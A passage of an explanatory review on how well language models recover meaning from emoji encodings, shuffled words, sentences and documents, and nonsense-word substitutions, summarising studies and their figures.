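| Ernie Bot 4.0 | 71.8% | 52.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 68.2% | 48.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.5% | 36.7% |

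Models tended to choose an emoji's figurative meaning. For the red lantern, 17 of 34 contexts called for the literal meaning, but Llama 7B chose it only twice. GPT-4 chose it 15 times, so its bias was much weaker.

These models are now old, and stronger ones may do better, but the emoji are still ambiguous. A pure emoji sequence makes the ambiguity worse. Each sentence in *EMODIS* came with an explanation in words, whereas the decoder in a round trip has only the other emoji as context, and those may be ambiguous too.

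### When a model reads a smile as code

Emoticons, such as :-) or a friendly ~ at the end of a message, are made of ordinary keyboard characters, many of which also have a meaning in programming. In *False Friends in the Shell*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a user who asked an assistant to delete a temporary directory and ended the request with a tilde. The assistant, built on GPT-4.1 mini, took the tilde to mean the user's home directory and issued a command to delete that instead.

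Jiang and colleagues wrote 3,757 coding requests that ended with an emoticon and gave each request five times to each of six models. On average, 38.6 percent of the responses did something other than what the user wanted. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate (34.2 percent) and GLM-4.6 the highest (43.8 percent). More than 90 percent of the faulty responses were valid code, so a syntax check would not have caught them.

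To stress-test the models, the testers favoured emoticons that most resembled code, so the rate for everyday messages is probably much lower. The measure also counts any code that behaves differently from the expected answer, including mistakes that a model would have made without an emoticon. Repeating the same requests without the emoticons would show how many errors the emoticons caused.

Warning the models about emoticons made little difference. In a smaller test, the warning reduced GPT-4.1 mini's error rate from 39.2 to 38.6 percent and increased GLM-4.6's from 49.0 to 52.6 percent. Emoji have their own codes and rarely appear in commands, so the confusion does not transfer directly to them. But emoji, like emoticons, can express a feeling or form part of the content, and a decoder has to distinguish these uses.

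### Emoji against other short codes

In their *SemanticZip* pilot of May 2026, Trukhina and Vashkelis compared emoji with other ways of shortening a prompt. Their five cases were a trip to Lisbon, three programming tasks and a research outline. For each case, they listed the facts and wrote six shorter or more structured versions. A decoder model, GPT-4o mini by default, then rebuilt the facts from each version.

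JSON is a common format for storing data as labelled fields. Trukhina and Vashkelis designed CCL-Core and CCL-Min as more compact notations. The ASCII code uses abbreviations and punctuation from an ordinary keyboard. In their weighted recall, each fact has an importance from 1 to 5, and the score is the share of the total importance that the decoder recovered.

| Format | Tokens saved | Weighted recall | Precision |
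|---|---|---|---|
| Structured prose | 19.1% | 0.956 | 0.967 |
| CCL-Core | 8.7% | 0.948 | 0.897 |
| JSON | −3.4% | 0.933 | 0.894 |
| CCL-Min | 39.4% | 0.874 | 0.933 |
| ASCII code | 46.5% | 0.802 | 0.975 |
| Emoji code | 34.7% | 0.698 | 0.928 |

The emoji code did worse than the ASCII code on all three measures. It also used more tokens and recovered less than CCL-Min. With a second tokenizer, the emoji code's token saving fell to 31.8 percent, while the ASCII code's barely changed.

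Trukhina and Vashkelis suggest two reasons: abbreviations such as "4d" and "costs" keep parts of familiar words, and a picture of a view could mean a viewpoint, a sunset or an evening activity. They add that they cannot tell from the pilot whether these causes, the density of the code or a poor choice of symbols was responsible. They also wrote all the codes themselves, so their skill with each format may have affected the results.

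The emoji code also contained letters. The printed example for the Lisbon trip includes "LIS", "Sintra" and "no-car". Some of the words may stand in for pictures that could not be printed, but no emoji could identify the town of Sintra. A version without letters would probably have lost the place names, and emoji are bad at expressing negations such as "no-car".

The scoring can also count a wrong fact as a match. The program compares four parts of each fact and gives up to 0.40 for the subject, 0.20 for the relation, 0.30 for the value and 0.10 for the type. A total of at least 0.72 counts as a match. If everything except the value is right, the other parts total 0.70, so a wrong value can pass if it slightly resembles the correct one. Trukhina and Vashkelis recommend repeating the scoring with a threshold of 0.65, but then even a completely wrong value would pass if the other parts were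 right.

The pilot used only five cases and one decoder, with no floor for comparison, so it cannot show how much meaning emoji preserve in general. It better supports the narrower point that emoji don't necessarily save more tokens than abbreviations.

### Compact text that people struggle to read

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, obtained much higher scores with a style they call BabelTele. They asked one model to rewrite a text for another in as few tokens as possible, allowing it to use words from any language, abbreviations, mathematical symbols and emoji. The first model did not see the questions that the second would later answer.

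In its headline result, BabelTele kept 99.5 percent of the meaning at 27.9 percent of the original length. Meaning was measured as accuracy on questions about the text, as a share of the accuracy with the original. The best pairings in a test of 214 multiple-choice questions also reached 99.5 percent. Claude answered 94.86 percent correctly from the original passages and 94.39 percent from GPT-5.4's versions, a difference of one question.

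Other pairings did much worse. DeepSeek's accuracy fell from 94.39 percent with the original texts to 69.63 percent with Kimi's emoji versions, which is 73.8 percent of its original accuracy. If we count only accuracy above the 25 percent expected from blind guessing, DeepSeek kept 64 percent.

Shorter input sometimes led to longer reasoning. DeepSeek used an average of 473 reasoning tokens per question when given the original passage and 2,493 when given Kimi's version. Working out what the shorter text meant therefore used up some of the tokens saved in the input.

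Zhu and colleagues also gave ten passages to university students and to Gemini 3.1 Pro. The students answered questions less accurately when reading BabelTele than when reading the original text, while Gemini's accuracy stayed high. Part of the difference may come from Gemini's knowledge of languages. A compressed court judgment in the paper mixes English abbreviations with Chinese legal terms, so someone who reads only one of the two languages could not follow it.

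That judgment also shows why we can learn little about emoji from BabelTele's results. The compressed version gives people's names in Chinese characters, sums of money in digits and laws by article number. Emoji play a small part. For example, a house emoji stands for the disputed property after the text has given its address. BabelTele uses written characters and numbers for the details that a pure emoji sequence would be most likely to lose.

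### A poem in emoji

The most ambitious claim for emoji comes from *The Flood and the Vessel*, a self-published literary essay (Cranes and Glas, 2026). Cranes and Glas had Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT, Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini each translate a poem called "ARK" into emoji. A new session of ChatGPT 5.2 translated the results back into English without seeing the poem. ChatGPT's emoji version had two parts, which the new session translated separately, so there were six reconstructions.

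Cranes and Glas divide the poem into five phases: exhaustion, saturation, compression, transfiguration and ingathering. They report that all five survived in every reconstruction, after passing through "a channel with zero linguistic content".

Cranes and Glas's own description contradicts the last part. Claude's version had English explanations beside the emoji, and ChatGPT's had English keys in parentheses. Cranes and Glas credit those keys with producing the most accurate reconstruction, so the decoder must have seen them. One reconstruction even included the place name "Glenbrook, MI", which emoji alone couldn't be expected to convey.

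Grok's version is a better test because Cranes and Glas say that it contained only emoji, with notes kept separate. The lines they quote from its reconstruction include "Screens glow" and "Spirals fold into spirals", which fit saturation and compression. The last quoted line, "Peace grows the mind upward", matches the original's final phase only on a generous reading, since that phase gathers ancient voices, sons and daughters, and pairs of creatures into an inner vessel.

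Cranes and Glas defined the phases, knew the poem and judged the reconstructions themselves. The phases are broad enough to fit many poems that move from weariness to renewal, and there was no unrelated poem as a baseline. A stronger test would give judges each reconstruction with ten poems, including the original, and ask which one it came from. Random guessing would be right 10 percent of the time.

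The reported losses are more convincing because they are easier to check and do not support the essay's main claim. The poet's name disappeared from every reconstruction, as did the title of the Allen Ginsberg poem that "ARK" mentions. All five encoders used a butterfly for "moth-bitten" because there is no moth emoji. The decoder then read the butterfly as a sign of beauty, although the original image was one of decay.

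The decoder also wrote lines with no counterpart in the original, such as "As if imagination itself were taking attendance". Cranes and Glas welcome these as new poetry. In a test of meaning recovery, such lines would lower precision.

### Keeping words out of the emoji

Explanations like Claude's are a form of leakage, because they give the decoder information by a route the test was supposed to block. Telling a model to use only emoji reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The prompt in *Two Emojis of Difference* forbade text and explanations, but the models still occasionally added ordinary characters. Klein and colleagues used a program to check that GPT-4's translations contained only emoji.

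A filter that relies on the Unicode character-encoding standard to identify emoji will let a date or price through, because the standard classes the plain digits 0 to 9 as emoji characters. It does so because they form part of symbols such as 4️⃣. The letter symbols that make up flags can also spell out words, so a tester must decide in advance whether to allow them. Titles, file names and translators' notes can also reveal the subject.

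If an encoder has added English explanations to the emoji, the tester can still measure their effect by giving one decoder the full version, another only the emoji and a third only the explanations. For example, if the decoders recover 80, 30 and 75 percent of the facts, respectively, the emoji added only 5 points to what the explanations conveyed on their own.

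## What happens when words or segments are shuffled?

Shuffling changes only the order of a text's words, so any meaning that is lost must have depended on that order. After word shuffling, older models kept most of their correct answers on tasks such as judging film reviews, but not on tasks that depend on grammar or on who did what to whom. Shuffling whole sentences leaves each one readable, but has lowered some models' scores by ten points or more.

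### Levels of shuffling

A tester can shuffle units of different sizes:

- **Words in a sentence.** "Mara lent her bicycle to Tom" might become "bicycle Tom her to lent Mara". The result is usually ungrammatical.
- **Sentences or premises in a passage.** Each sentence stays intact, but a pronoun may lose its referent and events may seem to happen in a different order.
- **Documents in a prompt.** Each document stays intact, and only its position relative to the others and to the question changes.

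Scrambling the letters inside words mainly tests how well a model copes with damaged spelling.

Insertion order is the order in which separate segments appear in a model's input. A tester randomises it by drawing the order by chance instead of keeping the one an author or search engine supplied. Without this step, a test may favour models that give the most weight to the first or last segment.

### Sampling orders and measuring disorder

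The number of possible orders of n segments is n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1. A tester can try all 120 orders of five segments but must sample from the 3,628,800 orders of ten. To make every order equally likely to be drawn, a program can swap the last segment with a randomly chosen segment (possibly itself), then repeat this step on the segments before the last position, and so on until only one is left. Every model should receive the same sampled orders, because otherwise differences between models may come from differences in the orders they received.

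Testers who can do only a few runs can rotate the segments instead: 12345, 23451, 34512, 45123, 51234. These five runs put each segment in each position once. But segments 2 and 3 are neighbours in four of the five, so rotation can't show whether keeping them together matters.

Some shuffles change word order much more than others. Sinha and colleagues required every word to leave its original position, but changing "Mara lent her bicycle to Tom" to "lent her bicycle to Tom Mara" meets that requirement, and the result is still easy to read. Kendall's distance is a better measure of how much the order has changed. It counts the pairs of items whose order is reversed, which equals the smallest number of swaps between neighbours needed to restore the original order. The distance in this example is 5, out of a maximum of 15. For n items, the maximum is n(n − 1)/2, and a random order averages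 half of that.

The Mallows model, from 1957, lets a tester control the amount of disorder. It gives each order π the probability

P(π) = e^(−θd(π)) / Z

where d(π) is Kendall's distance from the original and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When θ is large, the original order is the most likely result by far. When θ is 0, all orders are equally likely, and when θ is negative, the model favours reversal. For five items, the formula gives:

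| θ | Probability of the original order | Average distance (maximum 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 0.6 |
| 1 | 20% | 1.7 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 3.1 |
| 0 | 0.8% | 5.0 |
| −1 | 0.0009% | 8.3 |

A program can sample from this model by adding the items to a list one at a time, in their original order. Each new item goes at the end with weight 1, one place before the end with weight e^(−θ), two places before with weight e^(−2θ), and so on, because each place closer to the front reverses one more pair. With θ = 1, the second item stays after the first 73 percent of the time.

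The same θ shuffles a long text less thoroughly than a short one. With θ = 1, the average distance is about 17 percent of the maximum for five items but 5.5 percent for twenty. Testers who compare sentences of different lengths should therefore report the distance as well as θ.

In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) used the Mallows model to create altered versions of ten European languages and trained small language models from scratch on each version. The text was hardest to predict when θ was near 0, while completely reversed sentences were almost as easy to predict as normal ones. Reversal has the largest possible Kendall's distance, but it follows a simple rule that a model can learn in training. A model that is first given reversed text after training has not had the chance to learn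 that rule.

### The dispute over word order

In 2020 and 2021, several groups reported that models which seemed to understand language were largely insensitive to word order. Sinha and colleagues reported the best-known figure. They tested RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, on MNLI, a three-label test of whether one sentence follows from another. For 98.7 percent of the examples, the model gave the correct label to at least one of 100 reorderings of the words.

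That figure is weak evidence by itself, because random guessing would almost always succeed at least once in 100 tries. The average over permutations is more useful. When RoBERTa had labelled the original correctly, it also labelled 70.7 percent of the permutations correctly. A model that ignored order would have scored 100 percent on this measure. Across all examples, including those RoBERTa had originally got wrong, its accuracy on shuffled text works out at roughly 67 percent, compared with 90.6 percent on the originals and 33 percent for guessing. So RoBERTa used word order, but could do much of the task without it.

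Two experts labelled 200 of the shuffled examples and got 58 and 38 percent right. Sinha and colleagues contrast these scores with RoBERTa's, but they chose only permutations that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, so its score was 100 percent by design. The experts' scores show that the shuffled sentences were hard for people, but not how far ahead the model would have been on a random sample.

Sinha and colleagues also trained RoBERTa to be uncertain about shuffled sentences. The share of examples for which it labelled at least one permutation correctly fell to about 33 percent, with no loss of accuracy on normal sentences. The model's insensitivity to word order therefore came from its training, and further training could reduce it.

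In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) tested BERT, RoBERTa and a third related model, ALBERT, on tasks from GLUE, a widely used set of language benchmarks. They selected examples that a model had labelled correctly and shuffled the words of one sentence in each. In five of the six two-label tasks, the models still labelled between 75 and 90 percent of these examples correctly. Chance was 50 percent, so the models kept between 50 and 80 percent of their above-chance score.

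| Task | Correct after shuffling | Share of above-chance score kept |
|---|---|---|
| Does a passage answer a question? (QNLI) | 89.4% | 79% |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 84.0% | 68% |
| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 83.9% | 68% |
| Do two questions ask the same thing? (QQP) | 83.2% | 66% |
| Does one sentence follow from a text? (RTE) | 75.7% | 51% |
| Is a sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 50.7% | 1% |

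A film review that contains "thrilling" is probably positive wherever the word appears, so a model needs little else to classify it. The last task is different because shuffling a sentence normally makes it ungrammatical. The models usually labelled shuffled sentences "unacceptable", which was correct for the new text, but the scoring counted this as an error whenever the original sentence was acceptable.

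Pham and colleagues also swapped two nouns in a sentence, which usually keeps the grammar but changes the meaning. One question became "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?" The models judging whether two questions were duplicates kept 86.9 percent of their correct predictions after such swaps. This is stronger evidence of a fault than the shuffling results, because a grammatical sentence with a new meaning contains a definite change for the model to detect. Some swaps don't change the meaning, as in "cats and dogs", so a tester would still need to check which answers should have changed.

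### Can the original order be worked out from the words?

A reader can often work out what a shuffled sentence originally said. Given "chased", "the", "the", "cat" and "mouse", most people would guess that the cat did the chasing. This counts against Pham and colleagues' argument that a model that truly understood language would reject a shuffled sentence or guess at random.

Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021), in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*, tested how often a program could recover the original word order of shuffled sentences. Their method, IBIS, starts with a random order, cuts the sentence in several places and rearranges the pieces. It keeps the new order if GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, assigns it a higher probability than the old one, and it stops after 128 rounds without improvement.

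They then gave BERT three versions of each test sentence:

| Task | Original order | Random order | Order restored by IBIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (accuracy) | 83.7% | 65.5% | 79.4% |
| QNLI (accuracy) | 90.7% | 74.8% | 86.4% |
| SST-2 (accuracy) | 91.9% | 80.7% | 86.0% |
| CoLA (correlation × 100) | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 |

On MNLI, shuffling the words at random lowered BERT's score by 18.2 points, and IBIS recovered 13.9 of those points without seeing the original order. So most of the information BERT lost was still available in the shuffled words. This weakens the argument that correct answers to shuffled text show poor understanding, because the words often leave only one likely message. It also shows that BERT did not fully recover that message on its own.

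Whitammer and colleagues conclude that the words of an English sentence can rarely be rearranged to convey substantially different information. Their human ratings support a weaker claim. Three people compared 250 Wikipedia sentences with the word orders IBIS found for them. For sentences under 20 words, they rated more than half as similar or identical in meaning, and the share fell sharply for longer ones. Some of the rest were merely unreadable, but others changed the meaning. In one, an essay by Mao Zedong that furthered Marx and Lenin's thesis became an essay by Marx and Lenin that furthered Mao's.

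The main danger in a rebuilding test is that the model will produce a likely sentence instead of the original. A program that always chooses the likeliest order will restore "the hungry cat chased the scared mouse" even when the original was "the scared mouse chased the hungry cat". A tester can include both versions, shuffle them into the same list of words and check whether the model's answer states that either could be the original.

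### Clues that survive shuffling

In a related experiment, RoBERTa models trained on shuffled sentences did almost as well on GLUE as one trained on normal text. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues, 2022) found that these models had still learned something about normal word order, although their scores had seemed to suggest that order hardly mattered for learning language.

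The main reason was that the earlier experimenters shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens. If a word such as "unlocked" becomes "un", "lock" and "ed", those pieces stay together in the right order wherever the word goes. The model can learn from them that neighbouring positions are related. Shuffling after the split would scatter the pieces.

A weaker clue is that some original neighbours stay together by chance. In a random order of n words, any given pair of neighbours has a 1/n chance of remaining adjacent and in order, which is 20 percent for a five-word sentence and 5 percent for a twenty-word one. Another weaker clue is sentence length, because certain words are more common in short sentences. For example, "thank" often occurs in the short formula "thank you".

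Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict which of two words came first in a normal sentence, using the models' internal representations of the words. With the most training examples, the classifier was right 80.4 percent of the time for the normal model, 71.8 percent for a model trained on shuffled words, and 50.2 percent for a model with no information about position.

They also tried harder tasks. Training on shuffled words lowered scores by an average of only 1.75 points on two of them, but by 8.1 points on a second group that depended more on context. This group included sentences such as "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". To work out who "he" is, a model must know who explained the theory to whom, and the names alone give no hint. Many GLUE questions could be answered from key words, so GLUE had made word order look less important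 than it is.

These clues matter most for training experiments. When testing a finished model, shuffling whole words is usually better than shuffling tokens, which breaks up the words as well as changing their order. Mayer Martins and colleagues found that shuffling pieces of words made text harder to predict than shuffling whole words, especially in languages such as Finnish and Czech, whose words tend to be split into more pieces. A report is incomplete if it doesn't state which unit was shuffled, since that choice can change the result.

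### Languages with freer word order

In Czech, word endings show who does what. All six orders of "Robot maluje kočku" ("The robot paints the cat") are grammatical and have the same core meaning. One might therefore expect models to cope better with shuffled Czech than with shuffled English.

Mayer Martins and colleagues compared five languages with freer word order and five with more fixed word order. They found no significant difference between the two groups in how much harder random shuffling made the text to predict. The structure of each language's vocabulary better explained the differences among languages.

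*A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity* (2026) reached a similar result with a different test, in which two older multilingual models, mBERT and XLM-R, filled in missing words. Their average accuracy on normal text was 44 and 33 percent, respectively. Full scrambling reduced it to nearly zero in every language tested, including Russian, whose word endings carry much of the grammar. Models of this type had kept most of their correct labels on GLUE, so the same kind of damage can look mild or severe depending on whether the task requires a label or an exact word.

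Full scrambling also disrupts word order more than any speaker of a free-order language would. Czech speakers can move the subject and object, but they can't put an adjective or preposition just anywhere in a long sentence. A fairer test would use only reorderings that native speakers accept.

Even grammatical reorderings may not be neutral. In *Discourse Context Predictability Effects in Hindi Word Order* (2022), twelve native Hindi speakers read a sentence and then chose the more likely continuation from a pair, either the original next sentence or a grammatical reordering of it with a similar meaning. For about 90 percent of the 167 pairs, most speakers preferred the original. Hindi speakers evidently use word order to link a sentence to what came before. A model that is slightly less accurate after such a change may therefore be responding to a real difference in emphasis or fit, even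 though the facts are the same.

### Restoring a unique order

One way to test a model is to shuffle a sentence and ask for the original, but the same words can form more than one sentence. Suppose the original is "Mara lent Tom her bicycle on Monday". A model that returned "On Monday Mara lent Tom her bicycle" would have recovered the message but failed an exact match. It could also return "Tom lent Mara her bicycle on Monday", a well-formed sentence with the wrong message, because the shuffled words don't show who lent the bicycle to whom.

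Kang, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?*, avoided this problem by using fixed four-character expressions from Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Each has one customary order, like "safe and sound" in English. Native speakers removed any expression that had competing forms or whose characters could be rearranged into another expression. This left 3,543 expressions for the OrderProbe benchmark. Four characters can be arranged in up to 24 orders, so each expression has up to 23 wrong ones.

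Kang and colleagues tested twelve models between October 2025 and January 2026. Each model had to restore the expression and explain its meaning in one line. The table shows results for seven of them, both when they answered directly and when they wrote out a line of reasoning first.

| Model | Restored, direct answer | Restored, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 31.1% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.5% | 41.6% |
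| GPT-4o | 23.3% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.1% | 62.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.8% | 12.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.2% | 24.4% |

People restored between 46.5 and 88.6 percent, depending on the script. Without reasoning, no model exceeded 31.1 percent, and DeepSeek-V3.2's 42-point jump shows how much the prompt can affect the result. The models are no longer among the strongest, so the scores reflect typical performance in 2025 more than what is possible now.

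Average accuracy was 25.2 percent for Simplified Chinese and 5.7 percent for Korean. Picking one of the 23 other orders at random would be right 4.3 percent of the time, so the models were barely above chance in Korean. Unlike many Korean syllables, a Chinese character usually has a meaning of its own, which gives the model a clue to the whole expression.

Kang and colleagues argue that models can often retrieve the meaning of an expression without restoring its order. In one case, models were given the characters for "city", "topple", "state" and "topple", a scrambled expression for extreme female beauty. DeepSeek-V3 recognised the expression and gave its figurative meaning, while Qwen3 8B interpreted the characters literally and wrote about cities and states being destroyed. The automatic scores for the explanations are harder to interpret. Korean explanations were the most consistent across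 scrambled orders, but mainly because the models kept giving similar generic answers.

Memorisation both helps and complicates this test. A model can restore a customary expression only if it has met it, and the models did better on common expressions. As a control, Kang and colleagues invented new four-character expressions, assigned each a correct order and repeated the test. Accuracy was slightly lower, and they infer that the difficulty is not just a failure to recall known phrases. But nobody uses the invented expressions, so the assigned order may not be the only sensible one, as with free sentences.

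### The order of premises

In formal logic, the order of premises does not affect what follows from them. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested whether premise order affected the performance of four models. Each problem combined rules containing nonsense words, such as "If fum, then wozz", with a list of facts about a person called Alice. The model had to prove a conclusion step by step, and one invalid step made the whole answer wrong.

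They arranged the rules in five ways and used Kendall's τ to compare each arrangement with the order in which the proof uses the rules (1 is the same order and −1 the reverse). These are the results for proofs that needed twelve rules, with no irrelevant rules added:

| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
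| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

All four models did best when the rules were listed in the order the proof uses them. PaLM 2-L got steadily worse as the order moved further from this. GPT-4 Turbo did worst when the rules were moderately shuffled and better when they were fully reversed, an order that suits working backwards from the conclusion. A test with only one shuffled order would not have shown this difference between the models.

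The errors suggest that models struggled because they tended to apply the rules in the order they read them. When the next rule needed a fact they had not yet proved, they sometimes invented it. For PaLM 2-L, the share of answers with an invented fact rose from 8.5 percent when the rules followed the order of the proof to 30 percent when that order was reversed.

Chen and colleagues also rearranged the text of 220 school mathematics problems, leaving each final question in place. Accuracy fell from 94.1 to 85.0 percent for GPT-4 Turbo and from 67.3 to 51.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The testers had a program try different orders until a model failed, then used the failing order if it preserved the answer. The drops are therefore closer to a worst case than to the average effect of reordering, as with searches for harmful synonyms.

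In one of the rearranged problems, the correct answer depends on a single phrase. Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills. After getting home, he spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills. The text then mentions that he lost ten bills on the way home. The correct answer is still 240, because the loss came before the spending: 50 − 10 = 40 bills, half is 20, three times that is 60, and $1,200 makes 240 five-dollar bills. The printed model answer wrongly subtracts the ten bills at the end and gives 290. Without the mention of the journey home, 290 would be the natural reading.

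### The order of documents

Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, which searches a collection for relevant documents and puts them in the prompt before the question. *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models* (Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested how eleven models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, handled different document orders. Each of the 1,500 questions came with between 5 and 100 short extracts from Wikipedia, either in the search engine's order, in reverse or shuffled.

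Average accuracy was similar in all three orders. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the search engine's order, while the other models did best with the reverse order, which put the most relevant documents next to the question.

Individual answers were less stable. Cao and colleagues calculated an order-robustness score for each question:

score = 1 − 2σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the model's results across the three orders. If an answer counts as 1 when right and 0 when wrong, three equal results give a score of 1. If one result differs from the other two, σ is 0.471 and the score is about 0.06. An average score of 0.90 therefore means that correctness changed on about 11 percent of the questions, and 0.80 means about 21 percent. All eleven models scored above 0.80, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 0.90.

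Choosing the best of the three orders for each question would have raised accuracy considerably. Cao and colleagues take this as a sign that each question has its own best order. Part of the gain may come from ordinary variation between runs, which a tester could measure by choosing the best of three runs with the same order.

*Stable-RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a less reassuring result. The researchers gave Llama and Qwen models five documents, one of which contained the answer, and changed their order. The models' answers varied substantially even when the document with the answer came first, and even in prompts of under 1,000 tokens. The order of the other four documents therefore also mattered, so the models' difficulty was not just in using a document buried in the middle of a long text.

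The two studies' results may differ partly because they tested different numbers of orders. As with synonym rewrites, the more orders a tester tries, the more likely one of them is to spoil an answer. Model size may also contribute, since the detailed experiments in *Stable-RAG* used models with about 8 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues reduced the problem by collecting a model's answers under different orders and training it to prefer the correct ones, or to say "I don't know" when the documents lacked the answer. Llama 3 8B's average accuracy across three sets of questions and two search methods rose from 45.7 to 52.3 percent, and Qwen3 8B's rose from 48.1 to 50.3 percent.

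A tester can borrow the design of fixing one document's position while reordering the others. With five documents, the one that contains the answer can go in five places, and the others can be arranged in 24 ways for each place. Comparing the average scores for the five places shows the effect of that document's position, and the spread within each group of 24 shows the effect of everything else.

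### When the answer should change

A model should give the same answer after a reordering only if the order carried no relevant information. Independent facts meet this condition. If one extract gives a museum's opening hours and another its address, it makes no difference which comes first. Other texts do not:

| What the order conveys | First version | Second version | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
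| Cause | The lamp fell. The cat ran. | The cat ran. The lamp fell. | Whether the lamp seems to have scared the cat or the cat to have knocked it over |
| Instructions | Copy the files. Erase the disk. | Erase the disk. Copy the files. | Whether the files survive |
| Reference of a pronoun | Dana left. Priya came in. She locked the door. | Priya came in. Dana left. She locked the door. | Who probably locked the door |
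| Sequence in a story | Leo apologised. Nina shouted at him. | Nina shouted at him. Leo apologised. | Whether the apology came first |

Explicit wording can make the order of events clear even when sentences are shuffled. "Nina shouted at him on Tuesday. Leo had apologised on Monday" gives the same sequence whichever sentence comes first. Chen and colleagues excluded problems for which no other sentence order preserved the answer, such as those that told a series of events in causal order. A program that shuffles sentences automatically cannot be trusted to judge whether a new order preserves the answer.

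The same applies to documents. Separate encyclopedia extracts can usually go in any order, but a series of undated emails must stay in order because a later message may cancel an earlier one. If the prompt includes a statement that the documents are ranked by reliability, their order is evidence too.

A pair of problems with almost the same wording can show whether a model distinguishes the two situations:

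> A coat costs £40. The shop adds £10 to the price. Then it takes £5 off the price. What does the coat cost?

> A coat costs £40. The shop adds £10 to the price. Then it halves the price. What does the coat cost?

Swapping the two price changes in each problem, while keeping "then" before the second, leaves the first answer at £45 but changes the second from £25 to £30, because the £40 is now halved before the £10 is added. A model that ignores order will pass the first pair and fail the second, while a model confused by any reordering may fail both. A score that counts only unchanged answers would rate the model that ignores order as perfectly robust.

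## How much can a model recover from fragments and missing words?

Shuffling keeps every word, but other tests remove words or damage their letters. Models can often recover the subject of such a text, and sometimes most of its content. Names and exact facts are much harder to recover, unless the model already has them from another source.

### Nonsense in place of content words

In a test Lupyan and Yang published in February 2026, a program replaced the content words of 150 passages with nonsense, and GPT-5.1 translated the result back into ordinary English. The passages averaged 557 tokens and came in equal numbers from podcasts, scripts and fiction.

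The program separated each content word from its ending, swapped in a nonsense word and put the ending back. "A boy walked into a store to buy some gum" became "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe to glarn some scrill". Function words, numerals, punctuation and capital letters did not change, and a repeated word got the same nonsense word each time. The prompt included an explanation of the changes and an instruction to use specific words instead of placeholders such as "something".

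The mean similarity between translation and original was 0.59, and individual passages ranged from 0.34 to 0.99. Comparing each translation with an unrelated passage of the same genre gave a floor of 0.43. Lupyan and Yang do not rescale these figures, but if the ceiling is 1, the rescaling formula gives (0.59 − 0.43)/(1 − 0.43), or about 0.28. With a more realistic ceiling of 0.90, it gives 0.34.

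A score of 0.28 is hard to interpret in terms of facts. An unrelated passage usually has a different subject, so a translation that got only the subject right would probably score above the floor. Lupyan and Yang also found that mid-range scores are ambiguous, because a translation with the right gist and few correct details scores about the same as one with the wrong gist and some correct details.

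In one of their examples, Gemini's translation keeps the gist of a passage but gets the details wrong. The original explains that US federal law overrides state law, then describes how Massachusetts required extra information on hearing-aid labels and how federal courts stopped it. Gemini translated the principle correctly but replaced the example with one about warnings on cigarette packets.

### Which clues mattered

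To find out what the translations depended on, Lupyan and Yang made five more versions of the 150 passages:

- The first also replaced auxiliary verbs, such as "can" and "must", with nonsense.
- The second replaced both auxiliary verbs and prepositions.
- The third put everything in lower case and removed the numerals.
- The fourth removed all punctuation except the full stops between sentences.
- The fifth replaced every content word with the word BLANK and kept only its ending, as in "BLANKed" or "BLANKs".

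The first four changes all lowered the similarity score by a statistically significant amount. The fifth, BLANK, did not, which surprised Lupyan and Yang because it hides which words are the same. In the standard version, a reader can see that "phlaint" occurs nine times in a passage and look for a meaning that fits all nine places. Words that recurred were easier to translate, so one would expect BLANK to lower the score somewhat.

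With BLANK, some passages became unrecoverable and others came out much better than before, which the average does not show. One possible explanation, which the experiment does not test, is that nonsense words also mislead the model by resembling real words or splitting into odd tokens. Removing them may therefore have made up for the lost repetitions.

Passages with a higher proportion of function words were easier to recover, and spoken passages were harder than fiction or scripts. Lupyan and Yang also asked for a translation of each nonsense word. The ten best-translated words included "thank", "think", "know" and "want". Nouns were among the hardest to translate, and rare words were much harder than common ones. A model that recovers verbs like "know" but misses rare nouns will often identify the kind of event correctly but mistake who or what was involved.

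When GPT-5.1 received a passage one sentence at a time, its translations improved as the passage grew, and later sentences could improve the translation of earlier ones. In the printed example, the similarity score for a sentence about an old mare grazing on a hillside rose from 0.37 to 0.64 once the model had a longer passage. But the first translation describes a woman pacing in a small room, and the second describes a young person playing by a path. Neither mentions a horse or grass, so the similarity score can rise a lot while the main facts remain wrong.

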